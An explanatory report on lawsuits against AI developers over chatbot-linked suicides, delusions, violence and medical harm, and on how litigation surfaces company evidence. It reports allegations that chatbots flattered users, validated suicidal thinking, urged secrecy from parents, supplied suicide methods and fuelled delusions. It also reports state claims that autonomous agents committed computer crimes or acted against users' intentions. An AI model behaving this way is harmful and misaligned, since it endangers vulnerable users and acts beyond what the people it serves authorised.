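# Lawsuits over chatbot harm and what they reveal about AI developers

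## How does a lawsuit over a death produce evidence about a company?

Since October 2024, families, injured users and US states have sued the developers of AI chatbots over deaths and injuries that they blame on the software. In two of the best-known suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida and *Raine v. OpenAI* in California, parents sued after a teenager's suicide. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve similar suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, into one coordinated proceeding before a single judge, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the number had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

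Corporate harms have come to light before because many people were injured and courts forced companies to open their files. American smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and for more than forty years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, a Minnesota case that began in 1994 then made millions of pages of internal documents public, and these showed that the companies had concealed how harmful smoking was. Later plaintiffs used the documents in their own suits.

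Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that a system, misused or out of control, causes mass death or comparable damage. Until such a catastrophe happens, there are no victims to sue over it, and so no lawsuit through which a court could order the developer to produce documents. The chatbot cases are the first in which AI developers have faced a large group of injured plaintiffs. Whether the legal rules and documents from these cases could help hold a developer to account for a far larger harm depends first on what kinds of evidence a lawsuit produces and how reliable that evidence is.

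### What the family has to prove

Suppose a 20-year-old man in California talks with a chatbot for months and then dies by suicide. His parents find the conversations on his computer and sue the developer. Their lawyer has to divide their account into causes of action, which are separate legal routes to a remedy, each with its own list of things to prove. These lists also determine which facts are relevant, and so what the parents can later make the company hand over.

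In November 2025 the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles. Their nine causes of action, described in the law firm McGuireWoods' review *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), include negligence, strict product liability, wrongful death, a survival claim, unfair competition and a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged a suicide.

Negligence concerns the company's conduct. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003) requires proof that the defendant designed or supplied the product, that it did so negligently, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Under the Council's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), jurors decide whether the company was negligent by weighing what it knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity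 of harm against the burden of taking precautions. "Should have known" includes a duty to test, so a company that never tested its product can still be found negligent over risks that testing would have revealed.

Strict product liability concerns the product. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the leading California case on design defects, falling lumber hit a construction worker as he scrambled away from a high-lift loader. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer can be liable for a design that proves unsafe in hindsight, even if it took reasonable precautions. The court gave plaintiffs two alternative ways to show a design defect.

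Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about such a product. If they can, jurors rely mostly on their own sense of those expectations. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) cite decisions that generally bar experts from testifying about what consumers expect and treat scientists' knowledge as irrelevant. A family could therefore win on this test with very little evidence from inside the company.

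The risk-benefit test instead focuses on the company's design choices. A design fails the test if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Jurors can consider how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, and what that alternative's cost and drawbacks would have been. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden of proof moves to the manufacturer. The court reasoned that these technical matters are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer".

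That reasoning fits AI a little awkwardly. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does, and suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may therefore not fit. But in California the manufacturer has the burden of proof on this test, so if neither side can explain the model's choices, that should hurt the developer more than the family. Some of the alternatives the Shamblins propose, such as ending a conversation about self-harm, also don't require anyone to explain how the model works internally.

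Negligence and strict liability differ less in practice than in theory. A California appellate court wrote in 1998 that the two claims merge when liability depends on a design defect. The law also varies by state, although the tests in New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, *5.40D-1 Design Defect* (1999), resemble California's.

To win a failure-to-warn claim under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), the parents would have to show that the product carried a substantial danger, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it, and that the company gave no adequate warning. The danger must also have been known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the company supplied the product. The law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so the parents need not prove what its staff actually knew. The company can answer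 that nobody could have known at the time, or that the death would have happened even with a warning. Because it matters a great deal when the danger became known or knowable, a dated internal test report can be more useful than months of argument about what the field understood.

The death gives rise to two claims. In a wrongful-death claim, the parents seek compensation for their own loss. In a survival claim, the son's estate pursues the case he could have brought had he lived. *SB 447 has expired*, a March 2026 note by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that estates filing survival claims in California since 1 January 2026 can no longer recover for the dead person's pain and suffering. They can still recover economic losses and, in limited circumstances, punitive damages, which punish the defendant. Punitive damages in California require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, so the parents'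 lawyer has a strong reason to find out what managers knew.

State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection law, which lets a state accuse a company of deceiving the public without first proving that the product killed a particular person. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims. Private plaintiffs use related laws too. In their unfair competition claim, the Shamblins allege that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

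### From complaint to appeal

The imagined suit opens with a complaint, in which the parents describe the injury, explain how they believe the developer caused it and ask for a remedy. In federal court, anyone can read it through PACER, an online system that holds nearly all civil filings, according to the U.S. Courts' guide for journalists. No judge or opponent has yet tested the complaint's allegations, but in chatbot cases it often includes stronger evidence, such as quotations from chat logs. The Shamblin complaint quotes directly from months of conversations, which a family with the logs can do without the company's help. The quotations are probably accurate, though the plaintiffs chose them. A family's claims about the company's internal testing or motives are much less reliable at this point, unless they rest on leaks or published reports, because the family has not yet seen the company's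 files.

The developer will probably respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. Its lawyers may dispute the court's authority over the company, or argue that the law offers no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. To decide the second argument, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true. The ruling is public and can be an important statement of law, but it does not establish anything about what the company did. For example, a federal judge let claims in *Garcia* go forward in 2025 without finding that the chatbot was defective or that it had caused a death.

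A 2020 decision in a suit against the medical device maker Mentor Worldwide, which the Judicial Council of California cites, shows how much lighter the burden is at this stage. The patient needed only to allege a causal connection to get past the early challenge, though she would eventually have to prove that proper reports to the regulator would have reached her doctors in time to prevent her injury.

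A lawsuit produces evidence about the company through discovery. In federal court, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lets each side obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The rule excludes privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but includes material that would be inadmissible at trial. California's state courts apply their own rules, which are also broad. One factor in the federal test is the parties' relative access to information, which should favour a family when the company holds nearly all of it.

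Lawyers also take depositions, questioning employees under oath while a court reporter makes a word-for-word transcript, as the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains. Witnesses can be punished for lying, but they forget things, and by the time they testify they know what is at stake. Messages that staff wrote before anyone sued are usually better evidence of what they knew and when. But an email proves only what its author wrote, and the author may have been wrong or in a minority.

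Very little of the evidence from discovery reaches the public at first. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, and the evidence the parties exchange is not part of the trial record. A protective order, which limits who may see discovery material, often keeps the rest confidential.

After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, by arguing that no factual dispute needs a jury and that the law clearly favours its side. Lawyers attach exhibits to support these motions, and this is often how internal documents first enter the court file. The public can read them there unless the judge seals them. Unlike the complaint, the exhibits are evidence, but each side picks the extracts that help it. If the judge refuses summary judgment to the developer, the parents have shown only that a jury could reasonably side with them.

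The "overwhelming majority" of suits end before a jury hears them, according to the U.S. Courts. Judges dismiss them or decide them on motions, or the parties settle, often on terms that stay private. A settlement proves little by itself, because a company may pay either because its documents are damaging or because a trial would cost more.

If the parents get to trial, witnesses testify in open court and the other side can cross-examine them. The parents must show that their claims are more likely true than not. This standard, called preponderance of the evidence, is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A verdict in their favour would establish the developer's legal responsibility for this death, but it might not show which facts persuaded the jury. In *Barker*, experts disagreed about the loader's stability, its lack of a seat belt and the position of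 a lever. The jurors voted 10 to 2 for the manufacturer in a general verdict, which named the winner and gave no reasons.

The losing side can appeal. Appellate judges do not hear the witnesses again; they review the trial record, mainly for legal errors. In *Barker*, the California Supreme Court reversed the verdict more than seven years after the accident because the trial judge had given the jury a wrong definition of a defect. The court left the question of whether the loader was defective for a possible new trial.

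### What builds up as cases multiply

A single lawsuit rarely settles much about a company, but many lawsuits together produce a record of allegations, rulings, documents and testimony, and verdicts, which accumulate in different ways.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that they shared the same lawyers and that their complaints contained large identical passages. The eight complaints are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. Multiple lawsuits are stronger evidence when separate families submit their own chat logs and the conversations are alike. That similarity is a good reason to look for a common cause, though it doesn't prove there is one.

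Of the evidence a lawsuit produces, documents and testimony stay useful the longest. A genuine message can show that a particular manager knew of a risk on a particular date, regardless of who wins the case. If the message becomes public, or a court allows lawyers to share it, other plaintiffs can use it. But knowledge of a danger does not prove that the danger caused a particular death, which each family still has to show.

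A verdict has more authority, but it resolves only one plaintiff's claims on the evidence one jury heard, and another jury may disagree. Courts with many similar cases therefore often hold bellwether trials, which are early trials of representative cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

Appellate courts set precedent that the courts below them must follow, but trial judges do not. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the rule that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case. Other judges may still find the reasoning persuasive, particularly when a question is new and no higher court has answered it, as is the case with most questions about chatbots.

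California is stricter about its own trial courts. Their written opinions have no value as precedent, and later courts cite the California Court of Appeal's *Santa Ana Hospital Medical Center v. Belshe* (1997) for this rule. According to Hepler's *Citing Trial Court Decisions* (2025), lawyers in a California appeal may not cite these opinions even as persuasive authority, but they may cite the decisions of federal trial courts. They could therefore cite the federal *Garcia* ruling from Florida, but not an order from the San Francisco judge handling the coordinated cases against OpenAI.

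That judge's orders still control the coordinated cases. An appellate court would have to reach the same conclusions before they became law for the rest of the state, and that can take years. A company that loses a motion to dismiss usually can't appeal as of right until the case ends. In *Garcia*, the trial judge refused to certify an earlier appeal. If the parties settle first, there is normally no appeal, and the legal question stays open.

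## Who has sued AI developers over chatbot harm, and for what?

By early December 2026, families, injured users and states had filed roughly 90 suits against AI developers over chatbot harm. No court keeps a list of them all, so the figure is a sum of partial counts. The most careful published count is from NPR, the US public broadcaster, which reviewed court filings and found more than 30 suits over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them about ChatGPT (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*). After that count, lawyers filed 30 more on 2 September.

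The higher count, about 90, comes from adding up the groups of cases separately. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco included 33 suits on 1 December, and victims of one school shooting in Canada have filed 37 in federal court. Ten states have sued OpenAI. Families had at least six federal cases pending in late 2025 against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI app. A handful of other suits make up the rest. The true number is probably a little higher, since some filings get no press coverage.

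The total is a poor guide to how often chatbots hurt people. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and most people who are harmed never sue. A few law firms also decide which private cases go forward. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which formed in 2021 to sue social media companies, and Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, brought the *Garcia* case and most of the early suits against OpenAI. Edelson PC (2026), the firm behind *Raine* and the Canadian cases, takes a fee only if its clients win. Firms that work this way have a strong incentive to pick clients with vivid chat logs.

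The main cases are these:

| Case | Filed, and where | Defendants | Alleged harm | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | October 2024, federal court, Florida | Character Technologies, its founders, Google | Suicide, age 14 | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |
| *Raine* | August 2025, San Francisco | OpenAI, Sam Altman | Suicide, age 16 | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Lacey* | November 2025, San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Suicide, age 17 | In coordinated proceeding |
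| *Habib* | October 2026, San Francisco | OpenAI | Suicide, age 15 | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Shamblin*, *Fox* | November 2025, Los Angeles | OpenAI, Altman | Suicides, ages 23 and 48 | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Enneking* | November 2025, San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Suicide of an adult | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Brooks*, *Madden*, *Irwin* | November 2025, Los Angeles and San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Delusions | In coordinated proceeding |
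| *Hill*, *Works* | October 2026, San Francisco | OpenAI | Psychosis | Expected to join coordinated proceeding |
| *First County Bank* (Adams estate) | December 2025, San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft | Killing by a user | In coordinated proceeding |
| Soelberg estate | Federal court, California | OpenAI, Altman | Killing and suicide | Judge let it continue, April 2026 |
| *Gavalas* | March 2026, federal court, California | Google | Delusions, suicide | Pending in May 2026 |
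| Tumbler Ridge suits (37) | April and September 2026, federal court, California | OpenAI, Altman | School shooting | Pending in September 2026 |
| *Joshi* | May 2026, federal court, Florida | OpenAI | University shooting | OpenAI sought dismissal of a suit over the shooting, September 2026 |

### Suicide

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died, on 28 February 2024 according to the complaint filed by his mother, Megan Garcia. He had been talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for conversations with simulated people, and had grown attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that he became increasingly isolated as the attachment deepened. According to the complaint, in one of their last exchanges, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

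In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of supporting the product. She called the app "dangerous and untested" and brought claims of strict liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. Her central complaint was that Character Technologies had designed a product that drew a child into a relationship without adequate safeguards, not that the chatbot gave him one piece of bad information.

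In May 2025 the judge let most claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy that October, so no jury has evaluated Garcia's account. By then, other families had followed her with federal suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. One concerned a 13-year-old Colorado girl who died in November 2023, before Sewell.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, in the first wrongful-death suit against the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died on 11 April after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him instructions for suicide. They also allege that it offered to draft his suicide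 note. The complaint quotes a message in which ChatGPT told Adam that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings".

OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he misused the product. Its account of the transcripts is partly compatible with the parents' account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still, at other moments, encourage a teenager to keep things from his parents. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, which makes the parents' account more plausible but does not establish what happened to Adam.

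*Raine* applied Garcia's design argument about a role-play app to a general assistant that people also use for homework and work email. The legal claims are similar: wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. The Raines also sued up to ten employees and ten investors whom they could not yet name. Plaintiffs in California often sue unknown defendants as "John Does" and add their names once discovery identifies them.

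Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. Amaurie Lacey, 17, was the only minor among the dead. His father alleges that Amaurie turned to ChatGPT for help, and that it made him addicted and depressed and eventually advised him on suicide.

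The families in all four suicide cases accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and Zane Shamblin's parents also accuse it of manslaughter. They plead these crimes through negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence. Joshua Enneking's mother also alleges that ChatGPT told her son that only imminent plans with specifics would go to the authorities, and that nobody intervened when he later supplied such specifics. If the logs confirm this, a jury could find a possible failure in OpenAI's safeguards by comparing what ChatGPT told him with what happened, without relying on a theory of emotional dependence.

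The third adult death in the November suits is harder to interpret because a serious illness overlapped with heavy use of the chatbot, and their effects will be difficult to separate. Joe Ceccanti, 48, went into hospital with a psychotic episode that his wife, Kate Fox, blames on ChatGPT. He later resumed using it, stopped therapy and died in August 2025. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a July 2026 suit that raises the same problem. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to end his life.

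The newest case involving a teenager comes from Lebanon. Mathias Habib, who was 15, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges in its complaint that the conversations darkened after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak ideas he had not asked about. The San Francisco Focal reports that his father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, which shows little more than a preoccupation. The more serious allegation is that Mathias asked in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT carried on the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. He died on 22 April.

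His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he was a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If this is true, *Habib* does not have the complication in *Fox*. But this is the plaintiffs' account, and OpenAI has not yet questioned anyone about it under oath.

### Delusions without a death

Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden, who were among the November 2025 plaintiffs, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works filed similar suits in October 2026, alleging months of manipulation that ended in psychosis. According to Tech Justice Law, Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Both are recovering.

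Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May 2026 over psychological harm. He alleges that OpenAI failed to respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer. That claim should be easier to check than most, because messages to a company leave dated records with both the sender and the company.

Living plaintiffs can describe what they believed and when, doctors can examine them, and OpenAI can cross-examine them. California's new limit on what a dead person's estate can recover doesn't apply to them. Their injuries are less severe, but their cases could yield better evidence about how a delusion develops over months of conversation.

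The lawyers' summaries should be read with some caution. When the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned the San Francisco Superior Court to coordinate the first eight cases, they attributed an "AI-related delusional disorder" to every injured or dead user, including Adam Raine. Edelson's account of the *Raine* complaint contains no such diagnosis. The petition also lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden, who is alive, and gives Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. The lawyers were trying to show that the cases had enough in common for one judge to handle, so the petition's uniform wording is weak evidence that the injuries were similar.

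### Violence against other people

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia over months and validated his belief that she was a threat to him. Edelson describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit to connect a chatbot with a homicide.

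Soelberg's own estate then filed a separate federal suit, so the victim's side and the killer's side both blame ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the second suit improperly tried to litigate the same deaths in another court. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled only on whether the two suits could proceed at the same time.

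The largest group of cases concerns killings in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. According to the authorities, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026 and then herself. The eight were five students, a teacher, and her mother and half-brother, whom she had killed at home. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own complaints.

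Both sides agree that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and that the company deactivated it but did not tell the police. Altman has apologised for not telling them. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. The plaintiffs allege that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the public relations side overruled them. The complaints allege the overruling "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but cannot yet prove it. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part.

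The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued in May 2026. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT before the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, responding to a woman's suit over the shooting, argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are better placed to rebut the claim that OpenAI could not have known, since its own systems had flagged the user in their case months earlier.

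Google faces a similar claim over its chatbot, Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father alleges that Gemini drew him into an imaginary covert war and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Edelson filed the case in March 2026 and describes it as the first to allege that a chatbot helped plan such an attack. In April the firm also sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner fabricate psychological reports about her, which he used to harass her. According to that complaint, OpenAI's safety system had flagged him over "mass casualty weapons", and a human reviewer then restored his account.

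These cases are the closest in the group to misuse, in which one user's conversations endanger people who never agreed to use the product. They also raise the question of what a developer owes to strangers once its own monitoring has detected a threat. The same question recurs with larger dangers.

### Medical advice

A smaller group of plaintiffs complains of bad advice rather than emotional manipulation. A Chinese woman with epilepsy died after a seizure in February 2026, and in October her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

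In July a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over ChatGPT health advice that he alleges led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. A third case, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, concerns a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after relying on ChatGPT for guidance about drugs. In May, Tech Justice Law listed the case as active in San Francisco.

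The medical suits attract less attention but may be simpler to try. Experts can compare a medication schedule with accepted medical practice line by line, but there is no equally settled standard for how a chatbot should talk to a lonely teenager.

### One judge for the California cases

Most of the suits against OpenAI in California's state courts are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination puts similar cases from different counties before one judge, who can manage documents, witnesses and legal arguments together. Each family keeps its own case, and the judge does not have to try the cases together.

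On 14 November 2025, seven plaintiffs from the November filings petitioned to have their cases coordinated with *Raine*, making eight cases in all. In deciding whether to coordinate cases, California judges consider whether common questions predominate, how far each case has advanced, and the risk of duplicate work and conflicting rulings. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on a 1992 appeal in which the court favoured coordinating some 600 breast implant cases even though the manufacturers and designs differed. They pointed out that all eight ChatGPT cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

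The lawyers also estimated that the cases would involve depositions of at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and terabytes of electronic records. Few families could pay for that on their own. If the cases are coordinated, lawyers can question an OpenAI engineer once and use the transcript in every case.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers twelve cases, because four more had asked to join in January. He left out a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, because its lawyers had not shown that they had given proper notice. OpenAI filed a brief supporting coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the Adams estate, opposed it. Both are clients of Edelson. The order does not give their reasons. The Raines may have opposed coordination because they had the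 oldest case against OpenAI and stood to lose their lead and control over strategy. OpenAI could expect to argue each legal point once and to gain some time.

OpenAI did gain time, because the order paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, the families could not ask a court to force OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI could not challenge the complaints. Lawyers already in disputes about discovery still had to try in good faith to resolve them among themselves.

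In August, Judge Ethan P. Schulman, who oversees the cases, approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Rachel Lanier, one of the co-leads, had recently helped win a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Lanier Law Firm's announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, gives the number of coordinated suits as 19.

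Other counts from that period are higher, perhaps because some suits were still waiting to join. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge on 24 July that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. The total on 1 December was 33, well short of 50. Press coverage up to that date gives no trial date, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

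The Tumbler Ridge, Gavalas and Soelberg suits are not part of the proceeding because they are in federal court. Different judges may therefore answer the same questions about ChatGPT differently, including whether it is a product. In its San Francisco filings, OpenAI calls it "a software-based service".

### What the states want

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accused the company and Altman of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe and reliable, including for children. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting.

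On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main allegation is also deception. The states say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its non-profit status, its age ratings and a promise, which they say it broke, to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They cite harm from encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. California's suit in November brought the number of states to ten.

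The October suits also cover OpenAI's autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The states allege that these agents committed computer crimes or acted against their users' intentions. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints draw on OpenAI's admissions about an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents.

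Iowa's count may matter more for catastrophic risk than its place at the end of a consumer-protection suit suggests. A state can accuse a developer of deceiving the public before anyone is harmed. If Iowa's claim is allowed to proceed, the state could ask for records about testing and agents that would have little relevance in a lawsuit over a suicide. No court has yet decided whether these claims can go forward.

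States have also gone after Character.AI. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, over the dangers it says the app posed to children.

### How much the suits changed the products

Character.AI announced new safety measures in the same week that Garcia sued. A year later, in October 2025, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued and released them on 29 September 2025. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the main model at issue in the early suits, from ChatGPT.

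The timing makes it likely that *Raine* led OpenAI to introduce parental controls sooner. The other changes have more alternative explanations. By the time Character.AI restricted minors, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California had passed a law on them. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o in early August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and brought it back after users protested. When it removed the model permanently, it said very few people still chose it.

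After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI changed its guidelines on when to notify the police, once Canadian ministers had summoned its executives but before the first victims sued. Lawsuits therefore cannot have directly caused the change, although the company must have expected them. More generally, a lawsuit and the news stories about it reach a company together, and only internal messages could show which of them led managers to act.

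The changes also had limits. Mathias Habib's alleged conversations about suicide took place in March and April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If his family's account is right, the harm did not depend on that model. His father said the family had felt that their son was "totally safe" with ChatGPT, and parents who see no danger have little reason to turn on parental controls.

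## What did the court decide in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, ruled that Megan Garcia could pursue nearly all of her claims over her son's death. The court's *Order* (2025) dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The product liability, negligence, deceptive practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death claims went forward against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Garcia had agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet.

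At this stage Garcia's claims had to be plausible, meaning that the facts she alleged would let a judge reasonably infer that the defendants were liable. Conway had to assume those facts were true, so her description of how the companies behaved comes from Garcia's allegations.

Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the whole case, and that product liability law did not apply to its app because the app was a service.

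### Is a chatbot a product?

Florida's courts have no definition of "product" that fits software. The state follows a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. Character Technologies argued that a conversation app was nothing like these. Garcia conceded the app might have some aspects of a service but argued that it also had many aspects of a product.

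Precedent was mixed on whether software counts as a product. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. She lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas, which are not a product. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge let a man sue over the design of Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver who hit him. The judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than an idea expressed in it.

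Conway followed the reasoning in *Brookes* and divided Garcia's complaint in two. Some allegations concerned content, such as the characters' sexual conversations with Sewell and their remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

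The judge connected the two halves in one sentence, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A trial would have tested that assumption, which looks stronger for some defects than for others. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over, so an age check alone would have let Sewell, who was 14, use it. The check could have protected him only if the company had also restricted what teenagers could do in the app.

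### Is its output speech?

Character Technologies based its First Amendment defence on its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced, not on its own right to speak. In *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Calvert (2025) explains that this argument was attractive because the court would not have to decide whether the chatbot or its makers were speaking.

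People usually can't assert someone else's rights in court. Conway found that an exception applied, because courts have long let sellers defend their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that stopped her selling to young men but not to young women. Because Garcia wanted to restrict what Character Technologies could offer its users, Conway found that the company could assert those users' rights.

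To show that those First Amendment rights were at stake, Character Technologies still had to show that its characters' output was speech. The company compared its characters to people talking on social media and to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the US Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia responded that the First Amendment protects speech, not predictive text. She also argued that speech requires an intent to express something.

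Conway agreed with the company that Garcia had taken her intent test from cases about conduct, such as burning a flag, in which courts ask whether an act is enough like speech to deserve protection. But she reasoned that even ordinary speech has to be expressive, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) were expressive. The company had said that chatbots were similar to games, and Conway wanted to know how. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had said that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world.

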